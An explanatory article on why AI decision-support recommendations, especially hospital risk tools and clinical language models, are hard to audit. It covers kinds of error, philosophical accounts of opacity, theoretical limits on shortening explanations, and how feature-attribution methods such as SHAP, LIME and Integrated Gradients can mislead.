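# AI recommendations too complex to audit: what explanations reveal and how errors are found

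## Decision support, its data and its kinds of error

Decision support is software that gives a recommendation, score or ranking to a person who makes the decision. A doctor may get a warning about a patient, an insurer a score for a claim, a welfare office a list of files to open first, and a forecaster a probability of flooding. Older systems followed rules written by experts, which anyone with enough patience could read through. Many current systems use models fitted to past cases, sometimes millions of them. The person who receives the advice cannot check everything it is based on, but is usually still responsible for the decision.

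Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where use is already heavy. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital examined 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians put to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, and questions about treatment or diagnosis made up 47% of what physicians asked. (Three of the study's authors work for the company, which also supplied the data.)

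### How a model produces a recommendation

The running example is an invented hospital tool that takes 2,000 inputs about each patient on the wards and predicts whether that patient will deteriorate within 48 hours, meaning they will need intensive care or die. The inputs include the latest potassium level, the change in heart rate since morning, the number of drugs on the chart and the hour of the last blood test. Two thousand is a realistic number. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a paper on sepsis treatment that converts hospital records into sequences of coded entries, gives a median of 20,232 entries per patient, 1,058 of them distinct.

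To build the tool, developers collect past admissions whose outcome they know. They then choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. The simplest candidate multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀₀*x*₂₀₀₀))

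Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training program compares *p* with what happened to each past patient, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats this until further adjustments stop helping. The weight on potassium is therefore whatever value best fit the past cases, rather than one a person chose. A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, each feeding the next, so the effect of potassium can depend on the heart rate, the drugs and combinations of inputs that have no name in medicine.

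When a new patient arrives, the tool puts the 2,000 values through the formula without changing the weights and produces a prediction, say 0.23. The prediction becomes a recommendation when somebody adds a threshold, such as "alert the ward above 0.20". To set the threshold, people have to choose how many false alarms they will accept for each patient correctly flagged.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from the health-records company Epic and its research partners, the largest of which has a billion parameters. Comet predicts the next event in a patient's history, which may be a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory result or the passage of some time. To estimate a risk, the software generates several possible futures, each one event at a time, and counts how many include the outcome. If 5 of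 25 simulated futures contain a stroke, the estimated risk is 20%. Waxler and colleagues regard these futures as a form of interpretability because a clinician can read through one. That seems only partly right, since reading one shows the clinician what sequence the model predicts but not why.

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, apply the same principle to text instead of medical events. They predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and write their recommendations as sentences.

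### Three bodies of data

Each of these outputs draws on up to three collections of material, and a person may be unable to read each of them for a different reason.

The training data are usually the largest part of a system to audit. Comet was trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. Looking at one event per second, without sleeping, would take more than 3,600 years. Access is also restricted, because Epic opens the underlying database only to health systems that contribute to it. Once the model is running, the data affect its output only through the parameters learned from them.

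The input for a single case can also be hard to audit because there is too little time to read it. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, sampled 68 Stanford patients who had a median of 400 clinical notes each; the longest record had 9,319. The sample included only patients with at least 100 notes, so the median is high for patients in general, though perhaps not by much for those who come to hospital. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available at every adult emergency visit in one Wisconsin health system and found a median of 359 in 2022, or 58,662 words, excluding laboratory and radiology reports. Reading that many words at 250 a minute would take nearly four hours. An emergency doctor who takes three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes to read each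 patient's record, examine them and treat them.

The third collection is the documents a system retrieves. Many systems built on language models look things up before they answer. *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the usual two phases. Software first indexes the documents, and when a question comes in, it fetches the best matches and gives them to the model along with the question. PubMed, the biomedical literature index that many medical systems draw on, held more than 40 million citations in March 2025, according to LIMSWiki. Only a handful of documents reach the model for any one answer, so a doctor can read them all but cannot tell from them what the search left out.

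Developers now apply retrieval to the patient's own record, which is blurring the boundary between a case and an archive. In one set-up, Cahoon and colleagues split the notes into pieces of 4,000 characters and gave the model the 50 that best matched the question, about 50,000 tokens in total. Of the 68 patients, 65 had more text than that.

Philosophers call a process opaque to a person who does not or cannot know its relevant steps. The volume of data is only one possible cause of opacity.

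### Six kinds of error

A recommendation can be wrong through a fault in any of this material, or with none of it at fault.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | A case from the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A value for this patient is false, missing or out of date | A nurse types a potassium level of 7.1 for 4.1 |
| Target error | Developers train the system to predict a stand-in for what matters | They use transfers to intensive care as the outcome, so a past patient who got worse while the unit was full counts as stable |
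| Shortcut | The model relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold in use | Blood tests at 3 a.m. raise the score, because worried doctors ordered them; a patient nobody has worried about yet scores low |
| Change since training | The world has moved away from the data | The laboratory buys an analyser that gives higher readings for the same blood |
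| Wrong or misread source | A document is mistaken, or the system misreports it | A language model attached to the tool recommends a dose from a withdrawn guideline |
| Misjudgement of one case | Nothing above applies and the score is still wrong for this patient | A rare mix of drugs masks the usual signs, and the tool gives 0.03 to a patient whose chart warrants far more |

Wrong inputs and misread sources overlap in practice. Doctors often copy old notes into new ones, so a finding from years ago can appear current in yesterday's note. Cahoon and colleagues describe a case in which a model was asked about the most recent urinary infection of a patient with a kidney infection. Given the recent notes in bulk, the model merged separate admissions and missed the culture report, which was in the text but hard to find among the clutter. Its answer therefore left out which bacterium was responsible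 and which drugs would work on it.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a system misread patient records in ordinary use. The system, ChatEHR, loads a patient's record into a language model so that Stanford's clinicians can ask questions about it. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users, by the Shah Lab's count. The team broke 719 summaries from autumn 2025 into single statements and compared these with the record. They separated hallucinations, which have no support in the record, from inaccuracies, which contradict it, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half the summaries had at most one such statement of either kind, so most of the errors were in the other half.

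Cahoon and colleagues reported much less invention, with 99.2% of the statements in a sample of answers supported somewhere in the record. However, they used different tasks, models and tests. A statement passed if a search found one passage to support it, so an outdated diagnosis that had been copied through the record could easily pass. Their main concern was omission. The best of nine models included 78% of the facts that clinicians had accepted as part of the answer. Some of the shortfall comes from strict marking, since scores rose by an average of 12 percentage points when the researchers accepted whichever of several valid answers fitted best. Omissions are still hard for a reader to catch because every sentence in the answer may be true. The only way to notice what is missing is to read the record, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

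Even checking all 2,000 inputs on the invented ward against the chart would not help much with a target error, a shortcut or a change since training, because every input could be correct. The remedies also differ. Retraining on last month's data corrects for the new analyser but not for the target error, because that data also records transfers to intensive care, so the tool only gets better at predicting transfers. A tool that relies on a shortcut can pass the developers' own tests if they use data from the same hospital, where worried doctors also ordered blood tests at 3 a.m.

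Misjudgement is the hardest of the six kinds of error to identify. Suppose the tool gives a patient a 0.04 risk of deteriorating, and the patient deteriorates. The score may still be correct, since about four in a hundred patients who correctly get 0.04 will deteriorate. To call it a misjudgement, one has to argue that the information available at the time supported a higher score, which takes either a careful expert or many similar patients.

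### Errors in one case and errors across many

Some errors, such as the mistyped potassium value, can be found in a single case by checking the laboratory's report, but others show up only as a pattern across many cases. If the tool gives a risk of 0.10 to a group of patients whose true risk is 0.20, a nurse who follows ten of them will see one or none deteriorate more than a third of the time, and would then have no reason to suspect an error. An analyst with 1,000 of these patients would expect 100 to deteriorate based on the tool's estimate, but would find about 200. Chance typically shifts such a count by only about ten, so it can't plausibly explain the difference.

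Waxler and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Comet. They grouped patients by their predicted probability of an outcome, such as an emergency visit within a year, and plotted each group's prediction against the fraction who had that outcome. The largest Comet model was well calibrated, meaning that its predictions closely matched these fractions. Comparison across many patients can also expose unexplained weaknesses. Comet predicted outcomes for patients being treated for high cholesterol less well than simpler models built for the purpose, and its developers say the reasons remain unclear.

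Averages can also obscure errors within a group. If half the patients given a predicted risk of 0.10 have a true risk of 0.05 and the other half 0.15, the predictions look perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, and the analyst will find the fault only by separating patients according to a characteristic that distinguishes the two halves. A tool with excellent aggregate figures can also be badly wrong about an individual patient. Finding errors in single cases requires someone to look closely at the patient, while finding aggregate errors requires records of outcomes and someone whose job is to count them.

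### Who looks for errors

The user, here the doctor or nurse who gets the alert, can look at the patient and may know things that never reached the chart. But the user has very little time, sees outcomes only a few at a time, and is not always an expert on the question. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence concerned topics outside surgery. Users who notice a mistake often don't report it. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users leave feedback on its answers, which is part of why Shah and colleagues check a 10% sample of conversations themselves.

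A developer or auditor can do that sort of sampling, compare thousands of predictions with outcomes, and change an input to see how the score changes, but they rarely meet the patient. An outside auditor may also have trouble getting access to the system. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian, who objected that she could not assess OpenEvidence's sources or the precision of its search because it admits only people with a US clinician's registration number.

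The person affected knows some of the inputs best but has the least access to them. A patient may be the only one who knows that the heart attack on her chart was her sister's. But she will seldom see the values that went into her score, and may not know that she was scored. Shah and colleagues recommend specific notifications when AI influences a decision about care. Without at least a notification, she has no reason to ask what is on her chart.

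## What makes a computation too large for a person to follow

The usual definition of opacity comes from philosophical work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are, roughly, the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. He called a process essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. In his view, most simulations are essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

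Under this definition, the same computation can be opaque to one person and not to another. The simplest version of the invented hospital tool multiplies each of 2,000 inputs by its own weight and adds up the results. A nurse who gets an alert at noon does not know those 2,000 products, so the score is opaque to the nurse at that time. An analyst with a calculator could work through them in about five and a half hours, at ten seconds each. The score is not essentially opaque to either of them.

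People in different roles also need to know different things about a system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives the example of a bank that uses software to score loan applications. The teller needs to know what sort of value goes in the income field, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know which internal variables turn the inputs into a score. Even the engineer might not get much help from a full list of parameters, since neural networks often learn patterns that don't correspond to any single parameter.

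Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, restate the definition in terms of justification. They treat a computation as an argument for its result, with each step as a step of the argument. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them as it goes, or may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all against a set of rules. They call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time. Someone with unlimited time could survey any computation that ends, so in practice surveyability depends on the checker's time and memory, as Durán and Formanek acknowledge. They borrow the idea from the philosophy of mathematics, where some proofs are too long for any mathematician to check, even if a computer can check every line.

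Whether a person can follow a computation also depends on what they already know. Durán and Formanek mention the half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who understands it can accept its result without tracing the circuit every time, and a programmer who understands all the basic hardware this well can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". A large computation is therefore easier to survey if it divides into parts that a person can check once and then rely on, but trained neural networks seldom divide this neatly.

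The largest version of Comet, Epic's model of patient histories, has a billion parameters. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a model of this size takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format, and that a person reading English nonstop at a normal pace gets through about 4 billion bits a year. Just reading the parameters would therefore take about four years. To predict each event, a network of this type performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 60 years to follow the prediction of a single event, and Comet generates whole sequences of events to estimate one risk.

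Many cases could fall between the 2,000 multiplications and Comet, and San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Zednik points out that even essential opacity depends on practical limits such as time, money and computing power, so better tools for analysing models can reduce it.

Durán and Formanek warn that scepticism follows if people are justified in believing only what they can survey, because this would rule out most of what scientific computing produces. They reject that restriction and argue that the reliability of a process can justify belief in its results, a position they call computational reliabilism.

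### Secrecy, training and scale

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the way machine learning fits huge numbers of variables and the way people reason. Secrecy has little to do with a computation's size. The mismatch remains even when an expert can examine the whole system.

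Secrecy, lack of training and size have different remedies. The medical librarian who could not assess OpenEvidence because she had no clinician's registration number lacked access, which the company could fix by giving her an account. A nurse who has never seen a weighted sum could learn what one is in an afternoon. But if Epic gave all of Comet's parameters to a room full of statisticians, who would have both the access and the training, they would still need four years to read them. A company can't use complexity to excuse secrecy, because an outsider who cannot follow every step may still learn a lot from the training data, the choice of outcome and the test results.

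Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even skilled users can lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

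A person can have one of these without the others. Climate scientists may know the physical theory behind each part of a climate model and still lose track of what the whole model computes, because programmers have added many small fixes that make the parts work together but have no basis in the theory. Machine learning complicates functional transparency further because there are two algorithms to know, the training procedure and the rule it produces. The hospital tool's developers can describe exactly how training adjusts the weights without knowing the resulting rule.

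Creel also corrects Humphreys on speed, pointing out that even simple calculations run too fast for anyone to follow, but people can examine them afterwards. This makes record-keeping important for the hospital. If the tool overwrites each patient's inputs every hour, nobody can reconstruct yesterday's alert, even though the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

Creel argues against judging an opaque system only by its results, because scientists, modellers and the public all need transparency, and on some leading accounts a scientific explanation requires it. She adds that transparency makes it easier to find artifacts, which are unwanted results of the machinery itself, since often no independent method exists to check the output. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, whose sorting procedures keep about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Physicists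 can't go back to the discarded collisions to check whether a new sorting algorithm threw away something interesting. Hospitals are in a better position, because someone will usually notice if a patient with a low score ends up in intensive care.

### Signals without human names

Some models detect things that people can't see even when they know where to look. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google, 2018) describes a network that predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, it correctly told which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had studied such photographs for decades, but they could not do this and did not know what the network was using.

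The specialists had the photographs and the training. Following the computation probably would not have helped them either. Even someone who managed to check every multiplication would have confirmed only that the network computed its output correctly, and would not have learned what was different about the eyes.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that complexity is often not the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model. Researchers may instead lack evidence connecting the model's patterns to the thing it is supposed to be about, a gap she calls link uncertainty. An opaque network that classifies skin lesions can still be informative because dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence linking a lesion's appearance to cancer. Much less evidence of that kind supports a network that supposedly infers sexual orientation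 from photographs of faces.

Later work on the retina fits Sullivan's account fairly well. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network to predict sex and used visualisations of it to come up with 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They then measured these differences in new sets of photographs. Five held up, among them longer and more branched blood vessels in male eyes and a darker region around the optic disc. Ophthalmologists who had guessed no better than chance did much better after learning what to look for. The network's computation was as long as ever, but people now had names for some of the differences it could have used. (That a difference exists does not prove that the network relied on it.)

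Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. The predictions stayed accurate even when the researchers heavily degraded the images, and obvious candidates such as body mass index and breast density explained little. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter found that changing an image's contrast settings and field of view shifted the predictions, so at least part of the signal came from how hospitals had taken and processed the images. Correcting for such factors also reduced differences between racial groups in how often a diagnostic model missed disease.

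At first the two findings looked similar, because each was an accurate prediction from a signal nobody could identify. Measurements of eyes later showed that one signal was partly anatomical, and experiments with image settings showed that the other was partly a by-product of hospital practice. A doctor who received only the predictions could not have discovered this difference.

### How far an explanation can be shortened

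If a model is too long to survey, the obvious remedy is to give people something shorter. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) examines what is lost by doing so. It treats the model *f* and the explanation *g* as functions from inputs to outputs, so an explanation is a simpler model that imitates the original. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function.

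For an explanation of at most *k* bits, the smallest achievable error is the explanation error function:

ε(*k*) = inf { *E*(*f*, *g*) : *K*(*g*) ≤ *k* }

Here *E* measures how far *g*'s outputs are from *f*'s, and "inf" stands for the lowest value that the error reaches or approaches across all sufficiently short explanations. One can define *E* as the average difference over the inputs that actually occur or as the largest difference over all possible inputs, and the choice matters a lot. As *k* grows, more explanations qualify, so ε(*k*) falls or stays the same. It reaches zero when *k* equals *K*(*f*), because the model can then serve as its own explanation.

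Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns explanations below that length. If *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *f* and *g* give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*. That is impossible because *K*(*f*) is by definition the length of the shortest program for *f*.

The theorem applies to any model and any method of simplifying it, but we can conclude little from it about a particular case. If the hospital tool had 2,000 yes/no inputs, there would be about 10^602 possible patients. A short explanation could differ from the model's output for only one of them and match it for every patient who will ever live.

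How often a shorter explanation must disagree with the model depends on how much pattern the model has. At one extreme, a function's yes/no outputs are random, and the only complete description is a table of all of them. Rao argues that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. His proof supports this only for explanations up to about a sixth of the table's length, but that is still a severe limit. A useful medical model is nothing like a random table, though, because it couldn't predict anything unless similar patients tended to get similar scores.

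Rao's results for smooth functions, whose output can't jump when the inputs change slightly, are more relevant to such models. One can approximate a smooth function by dividing the space of possible inputs into small boxes and recording one output for each. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of 2,000 inputs into just two intervals again gives about 10^602 boxes. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are particularly hard to explain.

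This conclusion is too strong. The box method gives only an upper limit on the length required. The simple hospital formula is also smooth, but it takes only 2,001 numbers to write down. Rao also gives a lower limit, but it cannot hold for every smooth function, because a function that always outputs 0.1 is smooth and takes one number to explain. Having many inputs makes a short, accurate explanation difficult mainly when the inputs interact irregularly, so that each one's effect depends on the others.

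### Why one patient is easier to explain than all of them

A local explanation has to match the model only for inputs close to a particular case. Rao defines its error as before, but takes the worst difference only within a chosen neighbourhood of that case. An explanation that is accurate for all patients is also accurate for those who resemble Mrs Jones, so at any length the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one.

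A local explanation can also be far shorter than a global one, because much of a complex model may be irrelevant to any one patient. If the hospital tool had a thousand rules, each for a different combination of drugs, a global explanation would have to cover them all. If Mrs Jones takes warfarin and ibuprofen, an explanation for her and patients like her may need only the rule for that combination.

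Rao's formal argument uses an even simpler case. Suppose the score can change by at most *L* for each unit of distance between patients, and an error of δ is acceptable. Then everyone within a distance of δ/*L* from Mrs Jones has a score within δ of hers, so her score alone counts as an adequate explanation for the whole neighbourhood. If her score is 0.23 and δ is 0.01, "0.23" is accurate enough for all of these patients. Accuracy in a small neighbourhood therefore guarantees little, because "0.23" is useless to a doctor who wants to know why she got that score.

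Rao claims that the required length still grows very slowly for larger neighbourhoods, with the logarithm of the radius. His proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and relies on a short program to return the right value for each region without storing the values. The program would have to get those values from somewhere, presumably the original model, and then it would no longer be short. The argument is therefore unconvincing for large neighbourhoods, though it works for small ones.

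People who use a local explanation don't know which other cases it applies to. A doctor who learns that potassium raised Mrs Jones's score may expect the same for the man in the next bed, who takes different drugs and falls under a different rule. Local explanations also do little to expose errors that appear only across many patients, unless somebody collects and compares the explanations.

### Objections to counting bits

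Rao's theorems and those of Suzuki and Wang both measure the length of an explanation, which is a poor guide to whether a person can understand it. For example, a few lines of code can scramble a patient's record number into a score that looks random. Those lines are a complete explanation of the score, but a reader could find out a given patient's score only by running them.

Suzuki and Wang think an explanation must be short to be understandable, since people can read and remember only so much, but they accept that being short is not enough. A long text may be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, but they do not count this as an exception because such a text has a very short equivalent.

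Whether a computation has to be short for a person to follow it depends on what the person is trying to do. Shortness matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what the system will do in general, but much less to someone who wants to check one recommendation. For example, a table of doses by drug, age, weight and kidney function might have a million entries with little pattern. No short program could reproduce it and nobody could memorise it, but a pharmacist who wants to check one dose has to read only one row.

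Kolmogorov complexity also leaves out running time, a limitation Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. Modern models use the same parameters repeatedly, so following a run takes much longer than reading the description. In this respect, Durán and Formanek's notion of surveying the steps is closer than program length to the difficulty a person faces. No general procedure can compute *K*, so nobody can measure how far a given model exceeds what people can understand. Rao leaves measures closer to human cognition to future research.

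Another objection is that users rarely need an explanation that is right for every possible input. Doctors see actual patients, whose measurements tend to vary together. Rao's result supports this objection. If 1,000 measurements vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of an explanation that is accurate on average depends on the ten rather than the 1,000.

An explanation that is accurate on average may be enough for learning how a tool usually works, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for errors. It may match the model well on ordinary patients but badly on unusual inputs, such as the mistyped potassium level of 7.1 or the output of a broken sensor.

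### From the theorems to regulation

According to Rao's regulatory theorem, no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. He reasons that people can handle only limited complexity, while a model with unrestricted capabilities can be arbitrarily complex. Once a model exceeds that limit, any explanation simple enough for people to interpret must differ from the model somewhere, and the error is no longer negligible.

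The last step assumes that "error" means the worst error over all possible inputs, rather than the average over inputs that occur. It also assumes that the system's outputs are a minimum distance apart, as with an alert that is either on or off. With such an alert, one wrong output for one imaginary patient produces the maximum error. If the output is a probability that can take any value, the explanation might differ from the model by only one part in a billion, and the theorem does not show that such a difference is more than negligible. Rao's formula for the minimum error contains only the spacing of the outputs, which does not depend on the model's complexity, although he writes that this error becomes substantial as models grow more complex. A regulator can still ask for explanations that are nearly always right for real patients, because the theorem does not rule them out.

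The theorem also equates capability with complexity. But a much simpler model might perform just as well as a complex one, and the hospital could then use the simpler model and explain it completely. Suzuki and Wang address this gap by taking the difficulty of the task into account. They prove that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a computer could use it to recover the model's output probabilities to any desired precision.

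Their argument is about compression. Let *x* be an input, *y* the correct output and *C*(*y*|*x*) the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. One way to describe *y* is to supply the explanation, recover from it the probability *Q*(*y*|*x*) that the model gave to *y*, and add a code for *y* that takes about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. Likely outputs get short codes, so this last part is small if the model performs well. The whole description can't be shorter than the shortest one, so on average, leaving out some smaller terms,

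−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + length of the explanation ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*)

If correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. This constrains systems that produce long texts or images, but not the hospital tool, whose correct output is a single yes or no. One bit is enough to specify that output, so the right-hand side of the inequality is tiny and even a very short explanation satisfies it. Under their definition, "0.23" counts as a completely faithful explanation of one patient's risk, for much the same reason that it counted as an accurate local explanation under Rao's.

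Suzuki and Wang conclude that those who govern AI should assume explanations are always incomplete. That seems sensible for large generative models, but their proof covers only completely faithful explanations. It does not establish how good a short explanation can be if a few mistakes are acceptable.

Rao's practical advice is also more moderate than the theorem. He recommends that regulators state how much error they will tolerate and how long an explanation may be, and set different requirements for different purposes, since an auditor and a patient may need different explanations. He suggests that the EU's AI Act may contradict itself because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while staying accurate. But interpreting an output does not obviously require a short imitation of the model that is right on every input.

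### A fault spread over sixty inputs

A short explanation of the hospital tool's result can be accurate in everything it includes and still leave out the error. Suppose each of the 2,000 inputs raises or lowers a patient's score by 0.05. The score is in log-odds, which the formula converts into a probability, with 0 corresponding to 50%. For one patient, 1,000 inputs raise the score and the other 1,000 lower it, so they cancel and the score equals the constant *b*. Here *b* is −2.94, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^2.94), or about 5%.

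Now one of the hospital's data feeds breaks. It carries 60 of the inputs, 30 of which had each been adding 0.05 to the score and 30 each subtracting 0.05. The fault fixes all 60 at values that add 0.05. The 30 inputs that had been subtracting now add instead, which raises the score by 30 × 0.10 = 3.0, to 0.06. That score corresponds to a risk of about 51%, above the 20% alert threshold, so the ward gets an alert for a patient whose condition has not changed.

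The alert lists the five inputs that contributed most. Each contributed 0.05, so together they account for at most 0.25, one twelfth of the rise. But 1,030 inputs are now tied for the largest contribution, and if the software picks five of them at random, there is about a three in four chance that none comes from the broken feed. Even if all five were faulty, and a nurse looked up each one and found that it should have lowered the score, correcting them would reduce the risk only to 39%, which is still high enough to trigger the alert.

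Everything on the list is true. Printing all 2,000 contributions would not help much either, because the reader would have to notice that 1,030 are positive when 1,000 would be normal for this patient.

Adding up the contributions from each data feed works much better. The broken feed's total rose from 0 to +3.0, exactly as much as the score rose. If the signs of 60 inputs were independent, like coin tosses, their total would usually be within about 0.8 of zero. But many laboratory values get worse together in a sick patient, so a high total for one patient could be genuine. The analyst should compare it with the same feed's totals for other patients, because illness could not plausibly give every patient on the ward exactly +3.0.

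A page of feed totals is a poor explanation by Rao's measure, because nobody could use it to calculate the next patient's score, but it is enough to locate the fault. In Creel's terms, the algorithm and the code are working as designed, and the analyst lacked knowledge of this particular run. Sullivan's kind of evidence would not have helped, because the feed would still be broken even if all 60 inputs had a well-established connection to deterioration.

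However, the grouping has to match the cause of the fault. If the analyst had instead grouped the inputs by organ system, with 100 inputs in each of 20 groups and the faulty ones spread evenly among them, each total would have risen by only 0.15, well within the normal variation between patients. To find the fault, someone has to think of sorting the inputs by feed. The arithmetic is also unusually easy in this example because the score is just the sum of the contributions. When inputs interact, an analyst first needs a rule for dividing the score among them, such as Shapley values.

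## Feature scores and heat maps

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. One method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To use them on the hospital tool, an analyst starts from a baseline, such as an average patient, and switches the inputs one at a time to Mrs Jones's values, noting how far the output moves at each step. When inputs interact, the size of a step depends on the order of switching, so the analyst averages each input's steps over every possible order.

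For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the Shapley value is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of inputs other than *i* that have already been switched to the patient's values, *f*(*S*) is the output when only those inputs have been switched, and the sum is over all such sets. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

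With 2,000 inputs, there are far too many combinations to try. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear regression to the outputs, weighted so that its coefficients estimate these values.

SHAP also needs a rule for leaving an input out, since most models require a value for every input. In principle, it averages the model's output over patients who share the values already switched, but the software often treats the inputs as independent and fills the gaps with values from other patients. This can produce patients who could not exist, such as one with failing kidneys and normal kidney tests, and the model's output for them may mean very little.

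For the simple version of the hospital tool, the calculation reduces to multiplying each input's weight by the patient's distance from its average. If potassium has a weight of 0.5 and an average of 4.2, a patient whose potassium is 5.2 gets a score of +0.5 for it.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. These are sensible requirements for dividing an output among inputs, but a user may want to know something else.

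### Two inputs that both score zero

Suppose the hospital treats high potassium in diabetic patients with insulin and glucose together. Insulin alone can lower blood sugar dangerously, and glucose alone can raise it, so an alarm goes off if only one of the two is running. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the patient is getting insulin, and *x*₂ be 1 if the patient is getting glucose. The alarm is

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂

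For a patient on both, the output is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The baseline is a patient on neither, whose output is also 0. There are two orders in which to switch the inputs:

| Order | Change due to insulin | Change due to glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin first | 0 to 1: +1 | 1 to 0: −1 |
| Glucose first | 1 to 0: −1 | 0 to 1: +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs score zero, and the scores correctly add up to the difference in output between the patient and the baseline. But stopping either infusion moves the output from 0 to 1, so a nurse would be badly wrong to conclude from the scores that the insulin made no difference.

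### LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a model's behavior near one case with a simpler model, called a local surrogate. For a text classifier, LIME makes thousands of copies of a document with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then picks a few words, perhaps ten, and fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from their presence or absence. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

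For the insulin alarm, LIME's coefficients depend on those weights. If all four combinations of insulin and glucose have equal weight, both coefficients are zero, as with SHAP. If the patient's actual combination has weight 1, the two combinations with one infusion stopped have ½ each, and the one with both stopped has ¼, each coefficient is −⅓. The minus sign is correct for this patient, since each infusion is keeping the alarm off while the other runs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear formula that fits if the model is highly irregular even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

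Other methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient can miss inputs that matter. If a risk score rises with potassium up to 6 and then levels off, the gradient for a patient at 7 is zero, even though potassium is the reason the score is high. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the actual case *x*:

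IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

In practice this takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and for the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. The baseline for images is often all black, and a black pixel then scores zero however important it is, because *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ* is zero.

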